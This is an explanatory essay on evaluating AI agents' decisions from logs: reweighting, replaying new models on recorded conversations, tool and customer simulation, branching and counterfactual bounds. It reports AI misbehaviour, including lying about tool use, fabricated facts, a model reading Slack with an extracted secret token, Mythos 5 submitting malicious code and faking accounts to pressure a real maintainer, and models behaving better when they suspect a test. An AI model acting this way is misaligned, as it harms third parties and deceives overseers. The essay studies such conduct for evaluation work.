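The results were still uncertain because there were so few users. On a combined score of tool success, engagement and satisfaction, always using a tool had an estimated value of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The ranking also depended on how the researchers combined these measures. In separate estimates, never using a tool did slightly better on both satisfaction and an unweighted score for tools and engagement.

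The average may also hide harm to some users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. But there were only seven students across four groups, so this result could easily reflect one person's tastes. The coach may also have used tools mainly for harder questions, and the estimated propensities can't correct for anything missing from the log.

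Ozolcer and Bae treat every turn as a separate decision and don't claim to estimate a policy's long-term value. They could hardly have estimated it by weighting whole sessions, even with only eight options per turn. If the coach had chosen uniformly at random, it would have matched a fixed rule on every turn of a twelve-turn session about once in 69 billion sessions.

Choosing which language model answers a query is a similarly small decision. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router using only the score and cost of the model it picked for each query. On five familiar kinds of task, it averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model and 65.4% for the better of two routers trained on every model's results. This is evidence that one outcome per query can be enough to learn a good policy, but the experiment didn't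 test any estimate of a policy's value. The router drew its choices at random during training but always picks its top choice once deployed, so its deployment log would lack overlap.

Landesberg and Narayan expect reweighting to remain usable for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices between tools. The other results suggest that, for a choice between tools or models, the software should make the random draw itself and record the exact probability, which avoids the errors that affected the exact copy of Llama. They also suggest that every option needs a reasonable share of the traffic. If eight options are equally likely, about one in eight records will match any fixed rule, so 280 rated turns, the number in the health-coach study, would give only about 35 matches.

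The policies must also differ only in that choice. The company has to run a new model to find out how users would react to its writing.

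## Rerunning a new model on recorded situations

Replay is an alternative to reweighting in which the analyst runs a candidate model on recorded contexts and grades its responses. To estimate how often the candidate would misbehave in a certain way, the analyst can use

r̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ g(xᵢ, ãᵢ)

where xᵢ is a recorded context, ãᵢ is the candidate's response to it, and g is 1 if a grader finds the misbehaviour and 0 if not. Like the scoring of new responses that Landesberg and Narayan tested, this needs neither importance weights nor overlap.

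If the support agent had never escalated a complex complaint, the company could still run a new agent on the 400 recorded ones and see that it would escalate them all. But the company wouldn't know that escalation would satisfy 280 of those customers, because nobody escalated their complaints. Replay shows what the new agent would do but not what would happen as a result, so it is most useful when a grader can judge the response itself, for example by checking whether the agent claimed to have looked up an order when it hadn't.

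### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after its release, and calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
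2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use its rate in the simulation as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model.

The same graders score the simulated and the real responses, so an accurate forecast shows only that replay can predict the graders' counts. The forecast could look perfect even if a grader missed half of all lies in both settings.

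The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

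The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 was the stricter test. The researchers registered forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the baseline methods, and both corrections made their own method look less good by comparison.

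### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing safety tests use difficult prompts, selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. The tests cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of these cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

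Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, deployment simulation would have been right on nine out of ten changes and the difficult prompts on seven. Deployment simulation's successes on extremism also depend on very few responses. Its simulated rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which would be about one extra response in a sample of 200,000. Over all 27 changes, deployment simulation was right on 20 and the difficult prompts on 16.

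OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the forecasts of the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change can correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

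The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses. In "calculator hacking", the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Actual rate under GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
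| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

On average, deployment simulation did not forecast better than assuming no change (p = 0.66), although it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases, so a few categories with large errors largely determine the average. Deployment simulation's better score on lying about tools and its worse score on fabricated facts almost cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

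Deployment simulation was closer to the true rate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. But a company can't know before a release which rates will change, and assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories. I think the simulation was good at detecting large changes but too noisy to improve on the previous figures across all categories.

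### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be its simulated rate on conversations recorded with GPT-5.2, r(5.4 → 5.4) its simulated rate on its own conversations, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then

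r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total forecast error. On the right, the first ratio measures the error from the change in conversations, and the second measures that from the unfaithful environment. The two can cancel, for example if one is 2 and the other is 0.5.

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues calculate that in a perfectly faithful environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than about 2.5-fold, which implies that flaws in the environment caused at least an eightfold error here. They suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

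This separation is imperfect, because both rates in the first ratio come from the simulation. If the simulated browser rarely triggers calculator hacking, it can also hide the effect of a change in what users ask for.

A bias that stays the same from model to model affects forecasts of direction less than forecasts of the rate itself, because a forecast of direction compares two simulated rates. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 while the real one rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the simulation got the direction right even though both of its figures were too low.

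Older conversations may also be a poor guide. Misbehaviour rates often varied more over the life of a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, though their own forecasts used a longer period.

Replay can find misbehaviour that was absent from the original responses. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search would have found it in the simulated responses before the release. However, they ran this search retrospectively, and calculator hacking is their only example of a new misbehaviour, so the result provides little evidence of how many others the search would catch.

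Rerunning a model on recorded situations cannot reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

A major advantage of real conversations over artificial tests is that models find them harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests.

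### Forecasts from public conversations

Because outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last response in 100,000 of them. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Predictions from these results about which of two models would misbehave less were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

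*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Within each category, the model rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the messages predate the model by years.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, though that reasoning can reveal whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

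Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. A separate set of artificial safety tests had covered 11 of these models, and the two rankings of those 11 were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. They had no real misbehaviour rates for other companies' models, so the result shows that the two tests agree but not that their forecasts are accurate. They also used an OpenAI model as the judge.

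Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were largest in six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as their 3.6-fold average for misaligned behaviour, because an error factor is never below 1 and these six categories make up most of that group. It is still plausible that WildChat did worse on them, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages and so include few long tasks with tools.

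### When the agent uses tools

An agent may call tools hundreds of times before it finishes a response, and each result affects what it does next. Suppose the old support agent looked up an order and the log recorded "delivered". If the new agent issues a refund instead, the log contains no result for that action, and any later look-up should show the refund. Once the new agent acts differently, the rest of the recorded run no longer applies. This can happen at the first command, as it usually did in Gonuguntla's coding tasks.

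Connecting the new model to the real tools would not solve the problem. Files and websites have changed since the original conversation, and rebuilding their earlier state is often impractical. An untested model could also leak data or delete files during the test.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model generate the tools' results. They gave it several aids:

- The original episode, so that an identical call could get an identical result.
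- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, where the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

The test used about 120,000 coding episodes from OpenAI staff, recorded with GPT-5.4 and replayed with GPT-5.5. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the real and simulated endings of each episode and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

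A simulated tool result can look realistic and still be wrong. A report that all the tests passed is as plausible as a report that three failed, but an agent may cheat only after seeing a failure. Comparing misbehaviour rates in the simulated and real episodes is a better check than judging realism. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding episodes, the simulated rates matched the real ones to just about within the margins of error. This is probably the easiest case, since a model is more likely to repeat its own earlier tool calls than another model's, and the simulator can then copy the recorded results.

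OpenAI used tool simulation again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

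The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's episodes and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 30% to 69%. The replay gave both models the same tasks, so differences in the work can't explain the gap.

Part of Astra's advantage could come from how the models react to a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original episodes, which came from several models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, its advantage in real use would be smaller. Leaving out tasks where either model voiced this suspicion gave a reduction of about 57%, which is reassuring, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down. The simulation was also somewhat distinguishable from reality, since a judge picked the simulated episode as the real one 42.6% of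 the time.

### Simulating the customer as well

Deployment simulation stops after one response. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, though they were grading individual responses. But a support company wants to know whether the customer's problem gets solved, which may take several more messages.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the bank Nubank that simulates both the tools and the customers. A language model writes each customer message in reply to the agent's last one, so the conversation can change with what the new agent says. However, the customers are invented. Recorded conversations can help configure the simulator, but it doesn't continue any real customer's case.

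To test the simulator, they compared four versions of a card-delivery agent that had already served real customers. For each version, they graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on five pass-or-fail measures, such as whether the agent failed to reissue a card. The versions' average scores in simulation and in real use were highly correlated. But four versions can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the simulated and real rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time.

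Live tests provide stronger evidence. Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations of open-weight models on a later agent, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In an A/B test, the model they chose increased by 8.82 percentage points the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person. Customers' willingness to recommend the service did not change by a statistically significant amount. The simulation therefore helped them find a better model, though it may also have led them to reject an even better one.

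The simulated tools don't connect to the bank's systems, so if the new agent requests a replacement card in the correct format, the simulator can confirm an order that the real system would have rejected.

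## From a better policy to a verdict on one decision

Someone who says that an agent should have decided differently may mean that another policy would have done better on average, or that another action would have been better in one case. The first claim is about regret, the gap in average performance between the best policy in a stated set and the one that ran. A log can support this claim, but the analyst usually has to use the same log to choose the best policy and to estimate the regret, which inflates the estimate.

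### The best of many candidates

Suppose a company compares its current support agent with 20 candidate policies that are all exactly as good. Each estimated difference has a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent. The true regret is zero, but the highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.037, which looks like 37 more satisfied customers per 1,000. With 100 candidates the average is 0.050, and with 1,000 it is 0.065. The usual 95% intervals don't prevent the company from seeing an improvement that isn't there, because at least one of the 20 intervals will lie entirely above zero about 40% of the time.

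Estimates from the same log usually have correlated errors, which makes the inflation smaller. It also nearly disappears when one candidate is far better than the rest.

Sample splitting removes the inflation. The analyst chooses a policy using one half of the log and estimates its value on the other half, whose random errors didn't influence the choice. In the example, the second estimate would average zero, although its standard error would rise to 0.028 because it uses half the records. The AI Clinician study similarly evaluated its chosen policy on a second hospital database. This protection ends if the analyst uses the second half to choose again.

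The two estimates also bracket the best policy's value. If the estimates are unbiased, then on average

E[highest estimate] ≥ value of the best candidate ≥ E[value of the chosen candidate]

The held-out estimate can therefore understate regret, since the analyst may have chosen the wrong candidate.

A more cautious company might ask for a value that the new policy will almost certainly exceed. Philip Thomas and co-authors named this approach high-confidence off-policy evaluation in 2015. In its simplest form, if every weighted outcome lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

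V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the rule that resolves simple complaints and escalates complex ones, the largest weight is 2. With 1,000 complaints and δ = 0.05, an estimate of 0.82 gives a lower bound of 0.743, just above the current agent's 0.734. The usual normal approximation would give 0.784, but it can be badly wrong when a few records have most of the total weight.

If this rule was the best of 20 candidates, the analyst has to replace δ with δ/20 so that all 20 bounds hold at once. The lower bound then falls to 0.71, and the company can no longer be confident that the rule is an improvement.

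Long episodes make the simple bound useless. Over a shift of 20 complaints, the largest weight is 2²⁰, or about a million, so with 10,000 shifts the bound would be about 12,800 below the estimate. Clipping the weights helps. When outcomes can't be negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the clipped value is still valid. But the bound would be weak, because only about 24 of the 10,000 shifts match the rule throughout. All these bounds also rely on the usual conditions for reweighting.

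### One unhappy customer

Suppose the agent resolved a complex complaint itself and left the customer unhappy. Resolving satisfies 30% of such customers, and escalating satisfies 70%. Escalating would not necessarily have had a 70% chance of satisfying this customer, because that figure doesn't account for the bad outcome, which is evidence about the customer.

The log contains 200 complex complaints that the agent resolved, with 60 satisfied customers and 140 unhappy ones. Since the agent chose at random between the two actions, escalating all 200 would have satisfied about 140. Two very different mixes of customers fit these figures:

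| Kind of customer | First mix | Second mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied either way | 60 | 0 |
| Satisfied only by escalation | 80 | 140 |
| Satisfied only if the agent resolves the complaint | 0 | 60 |
| Unhappy either way | 60 | 0 |

In the first mix, escalation would have satisfied 80 of the 140 unhappy customers, or 57%, and in the second, all of them. Any figure in between is also possible. A larger log wouldn't show which figure is right, because nobody sees how the same customer responds both with and without escalation.

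*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this quantity the probability of sufficiency: the chance that an action would have produced an outcome, given that neither occurred. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) sets out sharp bounds on it, which it credits to Tian and Pearl. When the agent chooses at random, they reduce to

max{ 0, (q₁ − q₀) / (1 − q₀) } ≤ P ≤ min{ 1, q₁ / (1 − q₀) }

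where q₁ is the success rate of the alternative and q₀ that of the action taken. With 0.7 and 0.3, the limits are 0.4/0.7 and 1. The rates are themselves estimates, and with 200 records of each action the lower limit has a margin of about ten percentage points.

Recording more about each case can narrow the range. Suppose the complex complaints come in two equally common kinds, and that escalation satisfies every customer with the first kind but only 40% with the second, while resolving satisfies 30% with either kind. Escalation would certainly have satisfied an unhappy customer with the first kind of complaint. For the second kind, the chance is between 14% and 57%.

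### What a structural model adds

A structural causal model gives a single answer by specifying how luck and the action together produce the outcome. In the model, each outcome is a fixed function of the context, the action and a random term U, which represents everything else. The analyst works out which values of U are consistent with what happened, changes the action, and recalculates the outcome with those values of U.

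For complex complaints, let U be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one model, resolving the complaint satisfies the customer if U is at most 0.3, and escalating it does so if U is at most 0.7. This customer was unhappy after the agent resolved the complaint, so U is above 0.3. Given that, the probability that U is at most 0.7, and so that escalating would have worked, is 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

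In another model, resolving works if U is at most 0.3 and escalating works if U is above 0.3. The success rates are still 0.3 and 0.7, but escalation would certainly have satisfied this customer.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) explains that no data can distinguish between models like these. The first model satisfies monotonicity, which here means that escalation never displeases a customer whom the agent would have satisfied. Assuming monotonicity would fix the answer at 57%, but the assumption is doubtful in this case, because some customers want a quick reply and dislike waiting for a person, and the agent does better than the staff on simple complaints.

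With more than two outcomes, monotonicity is not enough to determine what an alternative action would have led to. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible states. Under the action taken, their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and under the alternative they are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The action taken led to state 2. One model implies that the alternative would have led to state 3, and another implies state 4.

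The first answer is odd because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability that rules out such answers. They also propose a type of model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the highest total. With two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

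Models that disagree about individual cases can still agree on averages. The first model above predicts that escalation would satisfy 80 of the 140 unhappy customers and all 60 satisfied ones. The second predicts that it would satisfy all 140 unhappy customers and none of the other 60. Both predict 140 satisfied customers out of 200. Checking a structural model against a policy's known value therefore can't validate the model's predictions about individual cases. Oberst and Sontag use their model to pick out episodes for experts to review, which is a less demanding use than reaching a final verdict.

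### Branching from a saved state

An engineer can save a software agent's state before a decision, restore it later, substitute another action and let the agent continue. Unlike replaying logged conversations, this also restores the agent's tools. Doing this many times for both the original action and the substitute gives each one's success rate from that exact point, with no hidden confounding.

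Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used branching to train agents that answer questions by searching, reading and checking passages. At a saved decision, they ran the agent's chosen action and an alternative, and the same unchanged agent finished both branches. They define an action's credit as

Δ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − B(h)

where Q is the average final score after taking action a with history h, and B is the average score after an alternative drawn from a fixed distribution.

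A decision's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. If resolving a complaint satisfies 30% of customers, its credit is −0.4 against escalation, which satisfies 70%, but +0.2 against a standard apology, which satisfies 10%. Meng and colleagues draw the alternative using only what came before the decision. If they chose it after seeing the action, a bad action could score well because it was compared with a worse one.

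The credit for an action also depends on which agent finishes the episode. Suppose the support agent could have asked for an order number. Asking would have been worth nothing if the agent ignored the reply, but a better agent might have used the reply to solve the problem. The claim that the support agent should have asked may therefore be true only if the better agent handles the rest of the episode.

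Running two full continuations for every decision is expensive, so Meng and colleagues predict each credit, replay a random subset, and correct the predictions:

Δ̂ = d + (S / q)(D − d)

Here d is the predicted credit, q is the probability of replaying the decision, S is 1 if they replay it and 0 otherwise, and D is the difference between the two branches' scores. The formula has the same structure as a doubly robust estimator and is right on average, but it can give an impossible value for a single decision. If d is 0.1, q is 0.25, S is 1 and D is 1, the estimate is 3.7, although no credit can exceed 1.

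The researchers tested accuracy on 2,000 decisions in a small environment where they could calculate every possible future. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116. Replaying the decisions most useful for training reduced this to 0.067, and replaying decisions uniformly reduced it to 0.065.

They then trained agents on two question-answering benchmarks, counting an answer as correct only if it came with all the supporting evidence. The agents scored 56.7% on HotpotQA and 36.8% on MuSiQue, 4.2 and 3.9 points above a method with the same access to replays. After a single training update from identical data, the advantage was only 0.12 and 0.36 points, and both confidence intervals included zero. The gains show that the credits help training over many updates, but they don't establish that each credit is accurate.

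An investigator can better judge one decision by replaying it many times. With 100 runs of each action and success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.13. But the probability that the other action would have prevented the original failure could still be anywhere from 57% to 100%, because the replays don't reproduce the randomness of the original run.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, study reruns that keep chance events as they were recorded. In their example, someone on a planet with three suns took shelter a day too late. Rerunning the case with the actual weather isolates the effect of sheltering earlier, whereas simulating new weather mixes in the effect of different weather. Their method needs either paired examples with the same chance events or a model that can infer the chance events behind an observation. They accept that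 several structural models may fit the same environment, since any of them gives an unbiased signal for training. However, the choice of model can change the verdict on a single case.

### Deleting one document

An investigator can also change what the agent saw instead of what it did. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had an agent answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They deleted the documents the agent read one at a time, each time keeping everything before the deleted document and rerunning the rest. They scored each deletion's effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches.

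One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage named Linda Lingle without mentioning a party, so a reader given only that passage couldn't answer. But the agent needed the name for its next search.

Across 23,322 deletions, a document's effect on the agent had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much it helped a separate reader shown only that document. About 35.7% of the documents helped the agent but not the reader. As the researchers acknowledge, that figure adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of documents helped the reader, so the figure would have been 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated.

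It is also unclear how many of these effects are due to the deleted documents themselves, because any change in the text can lead an agent to act differently, even with random sampling turned off. Deletion improved the final answer by about 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median effect was zero on all three measures. Rerunning the agent after a harmless edit, such as swapping two irrelevant documents, would show how much change to expect by chance. The results also come from a single agent with a 7-billion-parameter model.

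Deletion can also miss important evidence. If two passages give the governor's party, removing either one alone changes nothing, although the agent needed at least one of them.

### Testing an explanation of an agent's conduct

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

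The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", so one explanation was that it lacked evidence that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They summarised the transcript up to just before the model submitted the code, as agents often do when a transcript gets too long. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary, saying that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary, with another program simulating its tools.

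They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels. With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked separately, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

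A simple lack of information therefore doesn't explain the attack. The replays don't rule out a false belief, because the model sometimes still described the maintainer as simulated after the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusion depends partly on whether it lets the model finish its task. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, though many human programmers keep such files.

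All 15 catalogued kinds of invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is less telling than it may seem, because the maintainer was real and a model arguing so would have had plenty of valid evidence to cite. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than the other models tested, which is stronger evidence.

The replays began after the model had planned the attack, so they show what would have stopped it from continuing, which may differ from what would have stopped it from starting. The researchers had also replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary. Those words weren't necessary for the attack to continue, but they may have helped cause it originally. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, so the behaviour was not limited to one transcript.

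### When a correct warning makes things worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model assigned the higher risk to the failing run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or showed the agent a warning.

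On HotpotQA, the best version of this intervention lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% and another's from 57% to 54.7%, and left a third's unchanged at 70.3%. Most of the harm came from interrupting agents in their first two steps, when they already had the right answer.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of successful runs that fail with it. The change in the success rate is

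p·r − (1 − p)·d

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was 82%, so the pilot predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The pilot's estimate of d was uncertain, since only about one run in nine succeeded without intervention.

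The rates r and d include luck as well as the effect of intervening. If an agent solves a task half the time, a second run with no intervention will often "recover" a failure or "disrupt" a success. The net change is still a fair measure, because these chance recoveries and disruptions cancel out on average.

Accurate predictions of failure can still lead to harmful interventions, because they don't show whether the alternative would be better. A monitor might correctly predict that the support agent will leave 70% of customers with complex complaints unhappy, but escalating would still be a mistake if the staff left 80% unhappy. Tang and colleagues make the same point about agents that offer help unprompted, saying that offline classification accuracy alone doesn't predict whether intervening will help.

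### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

The agent resolved 540 simple complaints, and 54 of those customers were unhappy. Resolving was still the better decision for all 540, because it satisfies 90% of customers with simple complaints, while escalating satisfies 80%. By the same standard, resolving a complex complaint was the worse decision, even for the 60 customers it satisfied. A company that reviews only the complaints that left customers unhappy would criticise the agent for 54 good decisions and overlook 60 bad ones.

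Hindsight applies a different standard. Escalation might have satisfied any number of the 54 unhappy customers with simple complaints, from none to all, so the log can't show whether it would have helped a particular one. The methods in this section differ in the standard they apply:

| Method | Question it can answer | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret, with sample splitting | Would another policy have done better overall? | Average over the logged cases |
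| Comparing actions in the same recorded context | Which action was better, on average, in such cases? | Information in the log |
| Branching from a saved state | Which action does better from this exact point? | The full state, including parts hidden from the agent |
| Single-case bounds and structural models | Would the other action have worked this time? | Hindsight |
| Changing the evidence and rerunning | Would the agent have acted differently if it had known more? | The agent's response to information |

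Branching can be unfair to an agent because the saved state may contain facts the agent couldn't see. If a warehouse database lists a parcel as lost but the agent's tool reports it as delivered, every branch in which the agent refuses a refund may end badly. To judge the decision on what the agent knew, an investigator would have to average over many saved states that looked the same to the agent. A replay of one incident leaves out this average, which is part of Meng and colleagues' definition of credit.

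A decision can also be wrong even if nothing bad follows. AISI (2026) says the July attack caused no real-world harm, but the target was outside the exercise and the model had poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. Limits on the available actions can also excuse a decision that looks wrong on its own. If staff couldn't handle more escalations, a low success rate on the complex complaints the agent kept wouldn't show that it should have escalated any particular one.

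Legal fault can require more than one of these standards. Oberst and Sontag note that a malpractice claim must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" a breach in the standard of care. Whether there was a breach depends on what the doctor should have done at the time, while the "but for" test relies on hindsight. If a court applied the common civil standard of "more likely than not" to the unhappy customer with the complex complaint, the lower bound of 57% would narrowly meet it. However, with only 200 records of each action, the bound's margin of error would extend below 50%.
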